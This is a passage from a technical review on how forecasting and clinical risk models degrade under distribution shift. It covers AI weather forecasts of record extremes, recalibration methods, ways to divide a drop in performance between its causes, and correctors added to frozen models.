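But in the temperature example, the ideal forecast's shortfall also grows linearly. Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, prove a more general result. Suppose a forecast equals the true average outcome given everything known in advance. Keeping only the outcomes above a threshold discards the low ones, so the average of the rest is above the forecast. Raising the threshold discards the lowest of the remaining outcomes, so the shortfall grows or stays the same. The proof holds for one fixed set of prior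 information, while real error curves combine many places and dates and may not rise so smoothly. The result shows that a growing underestimate is not good evidence of a cap, though a cap could still exist.

Outcome selection also does not explain why HRES did better on the same records. HRES produces one possible future instead of an average, but in the temperature example, a single future drawn at random from the correct range would also be 1 °C too low on average on the 4-degree days. Zhang and colleagues knew about the forecaster's dilemma and ran further checks. In one, they used only cases in which both HRES and a version of GraphCast had forecast a record, and HRES still had smaller errors.

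Part of the explanation is that HRES predicts records more often. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), whose co-authors include the original paper's lead author, compared HRES with three AI models on 2022 data, using the same verification data for all four. When the study scored only the records that occurred, HRES again did best. It then counted misses and false alarms over all cases. The table shows the results for HRES and Aurora, the AI model with the fewest false alarms relative to its predictions.

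| Record type | Model | Records missed | Predicted records that did not occur | Predicted records per observed record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat | HRES | 47% | 65% | 1.52 |
| Heat | Aurora | 73% | 29% | 0.38 |
| Cold | HRES | 49% | 46% | 0.95 |
| Cold | Aurora | 65% | 22% | 0.45 |
| Wind | HRES | 62% | 62% | 0.99 |
| Wind | Aurora | 90% | 36% | 0.15 |

HRES predicted too many heat records, which helps it on a score that counts only records that occurred. For cold and wind it predicted about the right number, so overprediction does not explain its lead there. On a score that includes false alarms, HRES did much worse than all three AI models at longer lead times. But that score can penalise a false alarm three times as heavily as a miss of the same size. Further analysis showed that the models' forecasts were similarly informative about extremes and differed mainly in calibration. A user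 who worries more about missing a heatwave than about an unnecessary warning could reasonably prefer HRES.

### Ensembles and the choice of verification data

An average forecast can stay below a record even when there is a real chance of breaking it. An ensemble is a set of forecasts, usually a few dozen, of possible outcomes, and the share of them above the record is the forecast probability of a new one. The Brier score is the squared difference between that probability and the outcome, counted as 1 for a new record and 0 otherwise. A forecast of 20% scores 0.64 if the record is broken and 0.04 if it is not. The threshold-weighted continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) adds up such squared differences over every level beyond the record, so it also reflects the size of the event. Forecasters average both scores over all cases and take the thresholds from past data, so they cannot improve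 their scores by exaggerating.

*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compared two AI ensembles with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble over land in 2022. For heat records three days ahead, the Brier score of Google's WeatherNext 2 was 24% better than that of the physics-based ensemble, and WeatherGen's was 21% better. Standard statistical post-processing improved the physics-based ensemble's score by 14%. Between 39% and 45% of the records were higher than every member of the unprocessed physics-based ensemble, compared with 9% to 21% for the AI ensembles. The post-processed ensemble did about as well as the AI ensembles on this measure, but it predicted about 40% more records than occurred, which the measure does not penalise because it counts only actual records.

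Van Velthoven and colleagues tested four AI ensembles against the same physics-based ensemble for heat, cold and wind. When verified against ERA5, all four had better threshold-weighted scores than it for heat and cold records at every lead time. The improvement at two days was 18–34% for heat and 34–41% for cold, and by ten days it had shrunk to 2–10% and 9–17%. At thresholds two local standard deviations above the old heat record, the two-day improvement was 55–62%. However, only 28 observed cases exceeded those thresholds, and the physics-based ensemble predicted such events about eight times as often as they occurred. Much of the AI ensembles' gain therefore came from avoiding false alarms.

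The results for wind were less consistent. Three of the AI ensembles beat the physics-based one by 16% to 19% at the record threshold two days ahead, but GenCast-mini, a small version of a Google model, was 29% worse. Ten days ahead and two standard deviations beyond the record, U-Cast and WeatherNext 2 were also about 5% worse, and only ArchesWeatherGen kept its advantage throughout. Van Velthoven and colleagues also repeated the earlier comparison of single forecasts on a coarser grid. For observed wind records, HRES had smaller errors than the AI models whichever data the researchers used for verification. When they selected cases in which both HRES and an AI model had forecast a wind record, the AI model had the smaller error against ERA5.

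The temperature rankings depend heavily on which dataset is used to score the forecasts. The main alternative to ERA5 is HRES-fc0, the starting state of ECMWF's operational forecasts. Wessel and colleagues found 622,799 heat records for 2022 in ERA5 and 795,818 in HRES-fc0, but only 317,268 in both. In Van Velthoven and colleagues' comparison of single forecasts, the typical HRES error on one fixed set of heat records was 2.27 °C against ERA5 and 0.87 °C against HRES-fc0. The AI models' errors were between 1.40 and 1.49 °C against both datasets, so they were more accurate than HRES when scored against ERA5 and less accurate when scored against HRES-fc0, although the forecasts and the selected records were the same.

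The ensemble results also depend on which dataset the forecasts are scored against. Wessel and colleagues' main results use HRES-fc0, which was also used to fine-tune their AI models. Against ERA5, the physics-based ensemble had a better Brier score for heat records three days ahead. Van Velthoven and colleagues initialised three AI ensembles from ERA5 and scored them against HRES-fc0. These generally scored worse than the physics-based ensemble at the record threshold, though their relative scores improved at more extreme thresholds. Measurements from 5,778 weather stations are a more independent check, although both ERA5 and HRES-fc0 incorporate them. Against the stations, Wessel and colleagues' AI ensembles had Brier scores for heat records 7% to 19% better than the physics-based ensemble at lead times of 72 and 84 hours.

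This is good evidence that AI ensembles can forecast local heat records at least as well as the physics-based ensemble of 2022. The evidence that they can extrapolate is weaker, because a record in one town may resemble weather elsewhere in the training data, and both studies cover only one year.

### Cold bias in a warmer climate

AI weather models do have a systematic error that shows up without selecting cases by their outcome. Landsberg and Barnes (2025), in *Forecasting the Future with Yesterday's Climate*, averaged the errors of two models over all land outside Antarctica and Greenland for the northern winters from 2020 to 2025. Place and season are known in advance, so a good forecast should have an average error close to zero. FourCastNet, an NVIDIA model, was on average 0.35 °C too cold two days ahead and 0.45 °C too cold nine days ahead. Pangu-Weather was 0.26 °C and 0.07 °C too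 cold at the same lead times. The forecasts resembled the climate of 15 to 20 years earlier, or 20 to 25 years earlier in the eastern United States. The midpoint of both models' training data is in the late 1990s.

Nine days ahead, the hottest tenth of FourCastNet's forecasts was 0.91 °C too cold, while the coldest tenth was about right. Landsberg and Barnes suggest that the models saw too few examples of modern heat. Smoothing could also contribute if the forecasts are compared with the hottest and coldest tenths of observed temperatures. A forecast of the average varies less than the weather, so its hottest values are too cool and its coldest too warm. A general cold bias would add to the error at the hot end and cancel some of it at the cold end.

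In *Robustness of AI-based weather forecasts in a changing climate*, Rackow and colleagues (2024) found that three AI models still made skilful forecasts in simulated climates as different as a pre-industrial climate and one 2.9 °C warmer. Two of the three made forecasts that were too cold in the warmer climate, and two made forecasts that warmed in the pre-industrial one, as would happen if forecasts drifted towards the climate of the training data.

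The climate model ACE2 receives the carbon dioxide concentration as an input, but it was still 0.35 °C too cold over land in the winters of 1996 to 2010, a period left out of its training. Landsberg and Barnes found that its bias was largest in the regions and seasons that had warmed fastest.

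## Diagnosing the failure and recalibrating predictions

An operator who knows that a model fails, and under which conditions, still has to choose a repair. Adding one number to every prediction corrects some failures. Others require new data or a new input because adjusting the output cannot remove them. Statisticians' methods for telling these cases apart are most detailed for models that predict a risk, such as a patient's chance of dying in hospital.

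### Four kinds of misfit

A risk model gives each patient a probability p. The model's score for that patient is the logit of p, which is the natural logarithm of the odds:

logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

The logit of a risk is 0 at 50%, negative below 50% and positive above it. *One Goodness-of-Fit Test Is Not Enough* (Ebrahim, El-Kotory and Hussein, 2026) splits the gap between true and predicted risks into four parts and matches each part to the simplest correction that removes it.

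| Part | What is wrong | Typical cause | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intercept | Risks are too high or too low overall | The outcome is more or less common than before | Shift every score by the same amount |
| Slope | Risks are too extreme or too timid | Overfitting during development | Logistic recalibration, which shifts and rescales the scores |
| Link | The relation between score and true risk is curved | A transformation missing from the model | Flexible recalibration, such as isotonic regression |
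| Covariates | Patients with the same score have different true risks | A missing interaction, or an input whose effect has changed | Retrain or revise the model, or give it new information |

Each repair in the table can also fix the errors listed above it, so Ebrahim and colleagues advise acting on the lowest row in which a test finds an error.

Recalibration can't fix errors in how a model uses a covariate, because it changes only the model's output. Suppose a model predicts a 20% risk of death for each of 100 smokers and 100 non-smokers, and 30 of the smokers and 10 of the non-smokers die. Overall, 20% of the patients died, so the model looks perfectly calibrated. Recalibration would have to give both groups the same new prediction, and 20% is already the best single choice. Only a model that uses smoking differently can predict 30% for smokers and 10% for non-smokers.

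The electricity forecaster has the same problem if it predicts 40 GW for both a hot Saturday and a cold Monday. Raising every 40 GW forecast would correct the Saturday forecast but make the Monday forecast too high. The 3 GW correction for hot days works because it depends on the temperature as well as the forecast.

Developers cannot find intercept or slope errors by checking a logistic model on the patients they used to fit it. Maximum likelihood, the standard fitting method, chooses parameters that make the residuals sum to zero, both on their own and when multiplied by the scores. The average and spread of the predicted risks therefore always look right on those patients, and developers need data from other patients to detect the errors.

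Common tests can also miss covariate errors. The Hosmer–Lemeshow test compares predicted and observed events among patients with similar predicted risks, so it would miss the error in the smoking example. In simulations with new patients, it detected three kinds of covariate error in 46% to 58% of datasets, while the tests that Ebrahim and colleagues designed detected them in 96% to 100%. Their tests do not always distinguish one type of error from another. When only the slope was wrong, they also reported a link error in a third of the datasets and a covariate error in 14%.

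A large error in a model's average prediction can hide a covariate error. Ebrahim and colleagues developed a model to predict hospital deaths using patients with acute illnesses, then applied it to patients with chronic ones such as heart failure and cancer. The model predicted that 40.0% would die, but only 10.4% did. Tests on half of the chronic patients found only an intercept error. After the researchers corrected the intercept, tests on the other half also found a covariate error. It remained after every form of recalibration they tried, even though a plot of observed against predicted risk looked nearly perfect.

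### Logistic and isotonic recalibration

Logistic recalibration computes a new risk from the old one:

logit(p_new) = a + b · logit(p_old)

The operator collects recent cases with known outcomes and estimates an intercept a and a slope b by logistic regression, with the old logit as the only input. The intercept moves all the risks up or down. A slope below 1 makes the risks less extreme, and a slope above 1 makes them more extreme. If a is 0 and b is 1, the predictions don't change. The operator can also fix b at 1 and estimate only a, which is called intercept recalibration.

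Take a = −2 and b = 0.8, which Ebrahim and colleagues used to simulate a model that predicts a 40% average risk in a population where the true average is about 11%. For a patient with a predicted risk of 40%:

1. The old logit is ln(0.4/0.6) = −0.405.
2. The new logit is −2 + 0.8 × (−0.405) = −2.324.
3. The new risk is 1/(1 + e^2.324) = 0.089, or about 9%.

Recalibration lowers a patient's predicted risk from 80% to 29%. This patient still ranks above the other patient, because logistic recalibration with a positive b never changes the order of the predictions. It therefore cannot improve the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the outcome has a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen patient without it.

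*External validation and updating of NTCP models for radiation pneumonitis* (2026) applied these steps to a model that predicts lung inflammation after radiotherapy. Updating the intercept reduced the error in the average level from 1.805 to −0.045 but left the slope wrong. Updating both the intercept and the slope corrected the calibration but did not improve the ranking of patients.

More information can improve a model further. *Validation and updating of risk models based on multinomial logistic regression* (2017) updated a model that predicts the outcome of pregnancies of unknown location. On later patients, the original model had a Brier score of 0.172. Intercept recalibration reduced it to 0.165, logistic recalibration to 0.158, and refitting all the coefficients to 0.157. Allowing curved effects and adding the level of the hormone progesterone lowered it to 0.150.

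Isotonic regression can correct a curved relation between the score and the true risk. It sorts the cases by predicted risk and finds the step function that best fits the outcomes without ever decreasing. Suppose three equally large groups have predicted risks of 10%, 20% and 30%, and observed rates of 5%, 18% and 12%. The observed rate falls from the second group to the third, so the method merges them and gives both a risk of 15%. Because the method is so flexible, each step may rest on only a few cases and can easily follow noise.

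### How many outcomes recalibration needs

*Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction* (Ebrahim, 2026) reports a preregistered simulation that measured when recalibration helps. It compared conventional risk models with neural networks pretrained on artificial data tables. Because the patients were simulated, Ebrahim knew each one's true risk and could measure the average gap between predicted and true risk along a smooth curve.

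Recalibrating on 100 local patients worsened models developed on 500 patients. In one setting with a 10% outcome rate, logistic recalibration raised the error of the TabPFN-3.5 network from 1.5 to 3.5 percentage points. Recalibrating on 500 local patients gave large gains only where the original model was poor. For example, it cut the error of a penalised logistic regression developed on 200 patients, with a 3% outcome rate, from 1.9 to 0.8 points. Isotonic regression did worst with both 100 and 500 local patients.

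Sampling noise is the likely reason. With 100 patients and a 10% risk, the standard error of the observed rate is √(0.1 × 0.9/100), or 3 percentage points, twice the error that recalibration was supposed to remove. With 500 patients and a 3% risk, it is about 0.8 points, less than half of the original error of 1.9 points. When Ebrahim developed models on 3,000 patients from the target population, recalibrating them on 500 more raised the error of three of the four main models by 0.4 to 1.1 points.

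The population did not change in those simulations. Recalibration helps more when it does, as Ebrahim found with real stroke patients. In the development data, 80% of patients died or became dependent, compared with 55% in the new data. Recalibrating on 500 local patients cut the error from 20–22 points to 1.4–2.3 points.

In *Temporal maintenance of an adolescent suicide attempt screening score in national surveys*, Ma, Jia and Zhang (2026) studied how many new outcomes are needed to update a real model. They fitted a risk score to a 2015 survey of American students and applied it unchanged to four later surveys. Its AUC stayed between 0.852 and 0.860, but it overestimated the average risk in three of the four. They then updated the score 50 times per survey, each time with a random sample of new answers. With 1,000 answers, intercept recalibration gave close calibration in 76% to 88% of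 the repetitions, and with 2,000 it did so in 92% to 100%. With 250 answers, refitting all the coefficients lowered the AUC by about 0.04, and intercept recalibration did better than refitting in all 50 repetitions.

The number of parameters explains much of this difference. In *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models*, Schnellinger, Yang and Kimmel (2021) made quarterly updates to a model that predicts death within a year of a lung transplant, using about 456 new patients and 60 deaths each time. Recalibration estimated one or two parameters, while refitting estimated 15. Recalibration improved the Brier score from 0.118 to 0.113, but refitting left it at 0.118. When each update used two years of data, refitting also reached 0.113.

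Updating a model when nothing has changed can make its predictions worse. In simulations with a constant event rate, *Dynamic updating of clinical survival prediction models in a changing environment* (2023) found that every updating method gave worse calibration than not updating the model.

### Dividing a drop in performance

Covariate shift and concept shift can raise a model's loss at the same time. Analysts can separate the two effects by changing one factor at a time. Let L_old(x) be the model's average loss at input x under the old relation, and L_new(x) its average loss under the new one. Then

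rise in loss = (average of L_old over new inputs − average of L_old over old inputs) + average of (L_new − L_old) over new inputs

The first bracket is the effect of the changed inputs, and the last term is the effect of the changed relation.

In the summer with twenty hot days instead of two, the forecaster's mean squared error rose from 4.18 to 5.8. If new air conditioners also raise its hot-day bias from 3 GW to 5 GW, its mean squared error rises from 13 to 29 on hot days and reaches 9.0 over the whole summer. The change in inputs (more hot days) therefore accounts for 1.62 of the total increase, and the change in the relation between temperature and demand accounts for 3.2.

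This division depends on the order of the steps. If the analysts change the relation first, while only two days are hot, it accounts for 0.32 and the extra hot days for 4.5. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, avoid choosing an order by comparing the two relations only on inputs that are common in both the old and the new data. They train a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones and give the most weight to cases that it cannot place. Their method divides the rise into three parts, each with its own repair:

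- Familiar but harder inputs have become more common. Reweighting the old training data may be enough.
- The relation has changed for familiar inputs. The model needs new outcomes or an additional input.
- The model does badly on inputs that were rare in training. The operator should collect data on those cases.

In the electricity example, these parts come to 0.18, 0.63 and 4.01. Most of the rise is attributed to rare inputs because the old summer had only two hot days, which give little basis for comparing the old relation with the new one. The engineers should therefore collect data on hot days.

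Cai and colleagues tested the method on census data, using models that predict whether a person has a job. A model trained in West Virginia was 61% accurate in Maryland, and the method attributed much of the loss to a change in the relation between the inputs and employment. Adding education as an input raised the accuracy to 70% without any training data from Maryland. In a second test, young people were overrepresented in the training data, and the method attributed the loss to inputs that were familiar from training but harder to predict. Reweighting the data raised the accuracy from 69% to 80%. Both tests were favourable to the method because the researchers had created the problems themselves, the first by withholding education from the model.

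An average can conceal effects that differ between groups. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, test whether either kind of shift has caused a large loss in any sizeable subgroup, then look for the variables that explain it. They applied the method to a model of public health insurance coverage they had trained in Nebraska and used in Louisiana. Retraining the model for everyone raised the AUC from 0.692 to 0.730. Updating it only for the affected subgroup, using the demographic variables the tests had identified, raised the AUC to 0.748. The confidence intervals overlap, but retraining for everyone also damaged the predictions for another subgroup, where the AUC was 0.418, compared with 0.664 after the targeted update.

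In a second case, a model that predicts hospital readmissions lost 6.1 points of accuracy when the researchers moved it to another hospital. The tests pointed to the number of emergency visits, both because its distribution had shifted and because its relation to the outcome had changed. Singh and colleagues found that the two hospitals extracted this number differently. After they corrected the extraction, the changed inputs no longer caused a significant loss of accuracy in any subgroup.

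### Language models that propose causes

Statistical tests can point to a suspicious variable, but a person had to discover that the hospitals counted visits differently. H-LLM, a 2024 prototype by Rauba and colleagues, uses a language model for part of this search. It works in four steps.

1. A standard drift detector triggers the process.
2. A program summarises each column of data before and after the change. From these summaries the language model proposes several causes, each with evidence and a confidence score from 1 to 10. In one example the new data contained a negative insulin value, and the model gave "data entry errors" a score of 10.
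3. The language model proposes repairs, and a program carries them out on copies of the model or data.
4. The system scores each repair on a sample of data from after the change. It adopts the best one only if it beats doing nothing.

In their main experiment, Rauba and colleagues simulated a diabetes predictor, changed the relation between its inputs and the outcome, and corrupted 5% of the values in some columns. The table shows the accuracy afterwards.

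| Method | 2 corrupted columns | 8 corrupted columns |
|---|---|---|
| No retraining | 44% | 45% |
| Partial update with new data | 71% | 54% |
| Full retraining on new data | 70% | 50% |
| H-LLM | 93% | 68% |

H-LLM did better because it removed corrupted-looking rows before retraining. The other methods in the table did not clean the data, so a simple rule that deletes impossible values might have closed much of the gap. The researchers also corrupted the inputs of five public datasets by multiplying some columns by a constant, and H-LLM detected and reversed the change. Its accuracy was 70% on a poker dataset, compared with 49% for the best alternative, but only 56% compared with 54% on an airline dataset.

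Corruption of this kind is clearly visible in a summary of the columns, and H-LLM's diagnoses improved as the corruption became more obvious. The experiments are weaker evidence that it could diagnose a concept shift in which every column looks the same as before. Testing also works best with a large, clean sample of recent outcomes, so delays in receiving outcomes slow both detection and repair.

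Later systems restrict what the language model can do. *LargeMonitor* (2026) is for models that learn continuously from a stream of data. A multimodal model, which can read images as well as text, classifies a detected shift as coming from new classes, a new setting, corrupted data or a false alarm. Each diagnosis has a set of standard responses, such as skipping a corrupted batch or adding parameters for a new class. The paper reports better results than fixed rules, especially when several kinds of shift were mixed. *Agentic Self-Healing for Data and AI Pipelines* (2026) handles known failures with fixed rules and uses language models only for the rest. A policy then determines whether a person must approve the repair, and a final check confirms that the system has recovered.

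### Choosing between recalibration and retraining

Other systems choose a repair directly from measurements of reliability, without looking for a cause. *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival* (2022) describes COVID-19 survival models that measured their calibration error over the latest 2,000 patients and updated themselves whenever it exceeded 3 percentage points. The developers chose logistic recalibration because it improved calibration about as much as the alternatives and needed fewer patients.

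*Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift* (Rahman and Tabassum, 2026) proposes a policy that can also retrain the model. Once a year, the policy measures input drift, AUC and calibration error (the average gap between predicted and observed rates across groups of predictions). If drift is low, it does nothing. If drift is moderate, it recalibrates the model only if the calibration error is high. If drift is severe, it retrains the model, and also recalibrates it if either the AUC or the calibration error is poor.

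Rahman and Tabassum tested the policy on 1.35 million loans issued from 2010 to 2018. They set the cost of retraining at 5 units and recalibration at 1. Volatility is the average yearly change in AUC plus the average yearly change in calibration error, so a low value means steady performance.

| Policy | Mean AUC | Mean calibration error | Volatility | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No updates | 0.608 | 0.035 | 0.032 | 0 |
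| Isotonic recalibration every year | 0.608 | 0.026 | 0.042 | 9 |
| Retraining every year | 0.661 | 0.025 | 0.031 | 45 |
| Policy based on drift and reliability | 0.641 | 0.032 | 0.029 | 12 |

Yearly isotonic recalibration reduced the average calibration error but made performance less steady, probably because each year's curve fitted some of the noise in the previous year's data. The selective policy kept most of the AUC gain from yearly retraining at about a quarter of the cost. It retrained the model once and recalibrated it twice, which would cost 7 units at the stated prices, so the reported total of 12 probably includes the initial training.

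The policy's lead in volatility is weak evidence because Rahman and Tabassum chose its drift thresholds by their results on the same nine years, and the confidence intervals of all four policies overlap. Its calibration error was also higher than that of either yearly schedule. Because the policy checks input drift before anything else, it would do nothing after a pure concept shift, however large the calibration error became.

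## Adding a correction on top of an unchanged model

Sometimes a team cannot change a model. Several large pretrained forecasters are available only through interfaces that return predictions without exposing the weights. In a regulated or safety-critical system, even a small change can require a costly new round of validation. When many sites share one model, refitting it for one site changes it for all the others. A frozen model is one whose parameters stay the same after deployment. Its users can still attach a corrector, a small model that predicts the frozen model's next error and adjusts the output to offset it. Unlike recalibration, a corrector can use recent errors and other inputs as well as the model's output.

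### Adding the recent average error

The simplest correction adds a single number to the next forecast, either the latest residual or the average of the last few. Economists call this intercept correction. Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2026) recount in *A Novel Approach to Forecasting After Large Forecast Errors* that forecasters used such "add factors" for decades before anyone explained why they worked, and that critics called them "con adjustments".

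Clements and Hendry (1996) explained in *Intercept Corrections and Structural Change* that after a lasting change in the level of a series, a model fitted to earlier data keeps forecasting the old level. Adding the latest residual to the forecast removes the bias but increases the variance, because the residual contains noise as well as bias.

A short calculation shows when the trade is worthwhile. Suppose the last n residuals share a bias b and have independent noise with variance σ². Their average is b + ē, where ē is the average noise and has variance σ²/n. Adding this average to the next forecast cancels b but brings in ē, so the expected squared errors are

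without the correction: b² + σ²

with the correction: σ² + σ²/n

The correction reduces the expected squared error only if b² is greater than σ²/n, where b is the model's bias, σ² is the noise variance and n is the number of cases used to estimate the correction. On hot days the electricity forecaster has a bias of 3 GW and a noise variance of 4 GW². An offset estimated from four hot days reduces the expected squared error from 3² + 4 = 13 to 4 + 4/4 = 5. If the bias were 0.5 GW, an offset estimated from four days would raise the error from 4.25 to 5, and the engineers would need more than 16 hot days for a correction to reduce the error.

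Intercept correction can also help when the average error is zero but each residual resembles the one before. If successive residuals have correlation ρ, adding a fraction c of the last residual to the next forecast multiplies the error variance by 1 + c² − 2cρ. Adding the whole residual helps only if ρ is above 0.5, while adding half of it helps if ρ is above 0.25. *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (2026) applied the half-sized correction to the twelve monthly forecasts that Bates and Granger used in 1969 to show that the average of two forecasts can be more accurate than either one. The mean squared error was 196 and 188 for the separate forecasts, 150 for their average and 103 after the correction.

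A large residual may also come from a one-off event or a faulty measurement, and adding it to the next forecast creates a new error of the same size. Castle and colleagues therefore look for a second large error in the same direction before they conclude that something lasting has changed. They then test whether a step or a new trend explains both errors, because a constant offset lags behind a trend. If the hot-day bias grew by 1 GW with every hot day, a correction equal to the average of the last four residuals would be 2.5 GW too small.

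In their simulations, a change in growth rate at least four times as large as the noise produced a significant error at the first observation in more than 90% of runs. A change twice as large as the noise took two observations. They also applied the procedure to British inflation, which rose from mid-2021 to more than 9% in 2022. One set of forecasts followed the peak and the slowdown up to 16 months ahead. They made these forecasts after the event, but each used only the data available at its starting date.

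Robots can update such a correction at every step, because they observe the result of an action almost immediately. An, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Feedback World Model Enables Precise Guidance of Diffusion Policy*, correct a frozen world model, a network that predicts how a robot and its surroundings will change after an action. Their method keeps a running total of corrected predictions and compares it with what the robot observes. In its simplest form, the update reduces to

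new correction = (1 − k) × old correction + k × latest error of the frozen model

where k is a number between 0 and 1. This is an average of past errors that gives recent ones more weight. It cut prediction error by up to 76.4% in unfamiliar conditions. In seven simulated tasks the average success rate was 52%, compared with 43% when the robot used the uncorrected predictions, but part of that gain may come from a second change, to how the predictions steered the robot.

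### Weighting correctors by their past loss

A corrector that improves forecasts for one series can worsen them for another. In *Downside-Controlled Online Forecast Combination under Delayed and Revised Outcomes*, Kim, Byun and colleagues (2026) fitted a corrector to a simple frozen forecaster's errors on held-out data. The corrector reduced the mean squared error by 7.5% on readings from an electricity transformer but increased it by 5.2% on weather data. A published method that keeps adapting during use improved exchange-rate forecasts by 17.0% but worsened the transformer forecasts by 7.3%.

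Kim and colleagues avoid choosing one corrector in advance. They take a weighted average of three forecasts, which they call experts:

- The frozen model's own forecast.
- The forecast after a static corrector, a small network fitted once to the frozen model's errors on its training data. A cap limits how far it can move the forecast.
- The forecast after an online corrector, which starts from held-out data and takes a small training step after each batch of new outcomes.

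The weights depend on each expert's past loss ℓ, which is its mean squared error divided by the frozen model's error on held-out data. After each new loss, the program computes

new weight = old weight × e^(−0.1ℓ)

and rescales the three weights so that they add up to 1. Suppose the experts start with equal weights and their losses are 1.0 for the frozen model, 0.9 for the static corrector and 1.6 for the online corrector at every update. After 50 updates the weights are 37%, 61% and 2%. A single lucky forecast changes the weights very little, but a consistent advantage compounds.

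The calculation uses only forecasts whose outcomes have all arrived. A forecast for the next 96 time steps receives a loss only after the 96th outcome arrives, so today's weights always reflect forecasts made at least 96 steps ago. Some less strict methods also learn from the part of a forecast period that has already passed. When Kim and colleagues made one of those methods wait for complete outcomes, its improvement on the exchange-rate data fell from 19.9% to 3.3%.

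Because of the delay, the starting weights matter. On the exchange-rate data with another frozen model, the online corrector alone increased the error by 65%. Combining the corrector and the frozen model with equal starting weights did 5.8% worse than the frozen model alone. Kim and colleagues then ran the same weighting rule on separate held-out data. When they used the resulting weights as the starting weights, the combination matched the frozen model from the first prediction.

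They tested the full method on seven datasets with four frozen models each, or 28 pairs. Two of the models were large pretrained forecasters.

| Method | Average change in error | Worst pair | Pairs improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combination of three experts | −4.0% | +0.15% | 25 of 28 |
| Static corrector alone | −2.2% | −0.09% | 28 of 28 |
| Equal average of the three experts | −1.5% | +9.1% | 24 of 28 |
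| Intercept correction (average of the last 200 errors) | +18.0% | +33.1% | 0 of 28 |

The combination's best gain was 11.5%. The static corrector was slightly safer on these datasets, but it gained less than 1% where the pattern of errors changed over time. Intercept correction failed on every pair. With no bias to remove, correcting by the average of 200 independent errors would add only 0.5% to the squared error. But errors close together in time are similar, so 200 of them probably carry much less information.

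Under certain conditions, the weighting rule's total loss over T forecasts with K experts is guaranteed to exceed the best expert's by at most a constant times √(T ln K). The frozen model is one of the experts, so the bound also limits how much worse the combination can do than the frozen model. But that limit is loose on a short series, and the 0.15% is an experimental result with no theoretical guarantee.

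The method failed in some tests. When Kim and colleagues doubled the forecast period on the exchange-rate data, only 120 held-out starting points remained for fitting the online corrector. The trial run gave the corrector more than 96% of the opening weight in four of five runs, and the combination's error ended 23.0% above the frozen model's. In another test they added a fourth expert that updated quickly, so it had already changed by the time its losses arrived. On one dataset the combination did worse than all four of its experts, which is possible because the weights change over time.

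### Provisional and settled outcomes

Europe's transmission system operators publish their day-ahead load forecasts but not the models behind them, so outsiders can improve the forecasts only by adding a correction. Kim and colleagues did this for seven bidding zones, areas with a single electricity price. The table shows the change in mean squared error relative to the operator's own forecast.

| Zone | Static corrector | Online corrector | Intercept correction | Combination |
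|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hungary | −41.1% | −57.5% | −71.1% | −57.3% |
| Germany | −25.1% | −20.5% | −48.9% | −25.0% |
| Italy | −9.8% | +48.2% | −7.8% | −10.1% |
| Portugal | −2.8% | +1.1% | −15.0% | −2.4% |
| Denmark | +1.0% | +84.9% | +23.4% | −0.5% |
| Croatia | +0.1% | +35.2% | −2.7% | −0.3% |
| Belgium | +0.5% | +20.6% | −4.4% | −0.1% |

Only the combination improved forecasts in every zone. Intercept correction had the larger average gain, 18.1% against 13.7%, because several operators' forecasts have a bias that changes slowly. It did badly in Denmark, where the operator's forecast was the most accurate of the seven and had little bias to remove. When Kim and colleagues added intercept correction as a fourth expert, the average gain rose to 20.9%, but Denmark's error increased by 5.0%. Intercept correction had done well on Denmark's held-out data, so it started with 60% of the weight,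 and the first forecasts were issued before any new loss could reduce that weight.

These results use provisional load figures, which operators report within an hour. Settled figures arrive up to three months later, after the operators have checked the meters, and the two can differ considerably. An operator who wants to correct forecasts quickly has to learn from the provisional figures but may later be held accountable for errors measured against the settled ones. Kim and colleagues tested both choices.

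| Zone | Average gap between provisional and settled load | Learned from provisional, scored on settled | Learned from settled (30 days late), scored on settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hungary | 0.6% | −53.2% | −46.9% |
| Portugal | 2.2% | −0.1% | −9.2% |
| Croatia | 2.6% | −0.6% | −15.7% |
| Belgium | 3.2% | +0.2% | −6.5% |
| Denmark | 3.9% | +0.4% | −11.2% |
| Germany | 5.9% | −25.0% | −43.7% |
| Italy | 9.4% | +6.2% | −50.2% |

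In Italy, the same forecasts went from a 10.1% improvement when measured against the provisional figures to a 6.2% deterioration when measured against the settled ones. Changing the experts' weights cannot fix this. If the settled load is 2 GW above the provisional load, every expert that learned from provisional data will be about 2 GW too low, and so will any weighted average of them whose weights add up to 1.

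Learning from settled outcomes restored the gain in all seven zones, even with a 30-day delay. Kim and colleagues could not test the full three-month delay because the trial run would have used 291 of the 297 held-out days, leaving almost nothing for fitting the online corrector. They also tried a simpler correction that multiplies the operator's forecast by the typical ratio of settled to provisional load at each hour. This reduced Italy's error by 81.8%, more than the combination did. In Denmark, the ratio later drifted by three percentage points, and the fixed correction increased the error by 66%.

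### Ridge regression and selective correction

Ridge regression, a linear regression with a penalty λ on large coefficients, falls between a single offset and a neural network in complexity. If the only coefficient is an offset, the penalty multiplies the average residual by n/(n + λ). With four hot days and λ = 1, the engineers would add 80% of the average residual. For a bias of 3 GW, the expected squared error is 5.0, the same as if they added the full average. For a bias of 0.5 GW, it is 4.65 instead of 5, but leaving the forecast alone would give 4.25, so the penalty only partly removes the error added by an unnecessary correction.

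Fujimoto and Nishi (2026), in *Local and Global Recursive Ridge Regression for Online Residual Correction*, use ridge regression to predict the shape of the next 24 errors from the shapes of the frozen model's forecast and the latest 24 observations, plus the last observed value. They describe each shape by the strengths of its eight slowest waves. The regression stores only running sums, in which the influence of old data halves every 128 blocks of 24 observations.

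Across 126 combinations of dataset, frozen model and training run, this method reduced the mean squared error by 14.55% on average. The best competing method, ELF, reduced it by 12.98% and needed 15 to 17 times as much memory, though it achieved a larger reduction on road-traffic data (15.9% against 13.0%).

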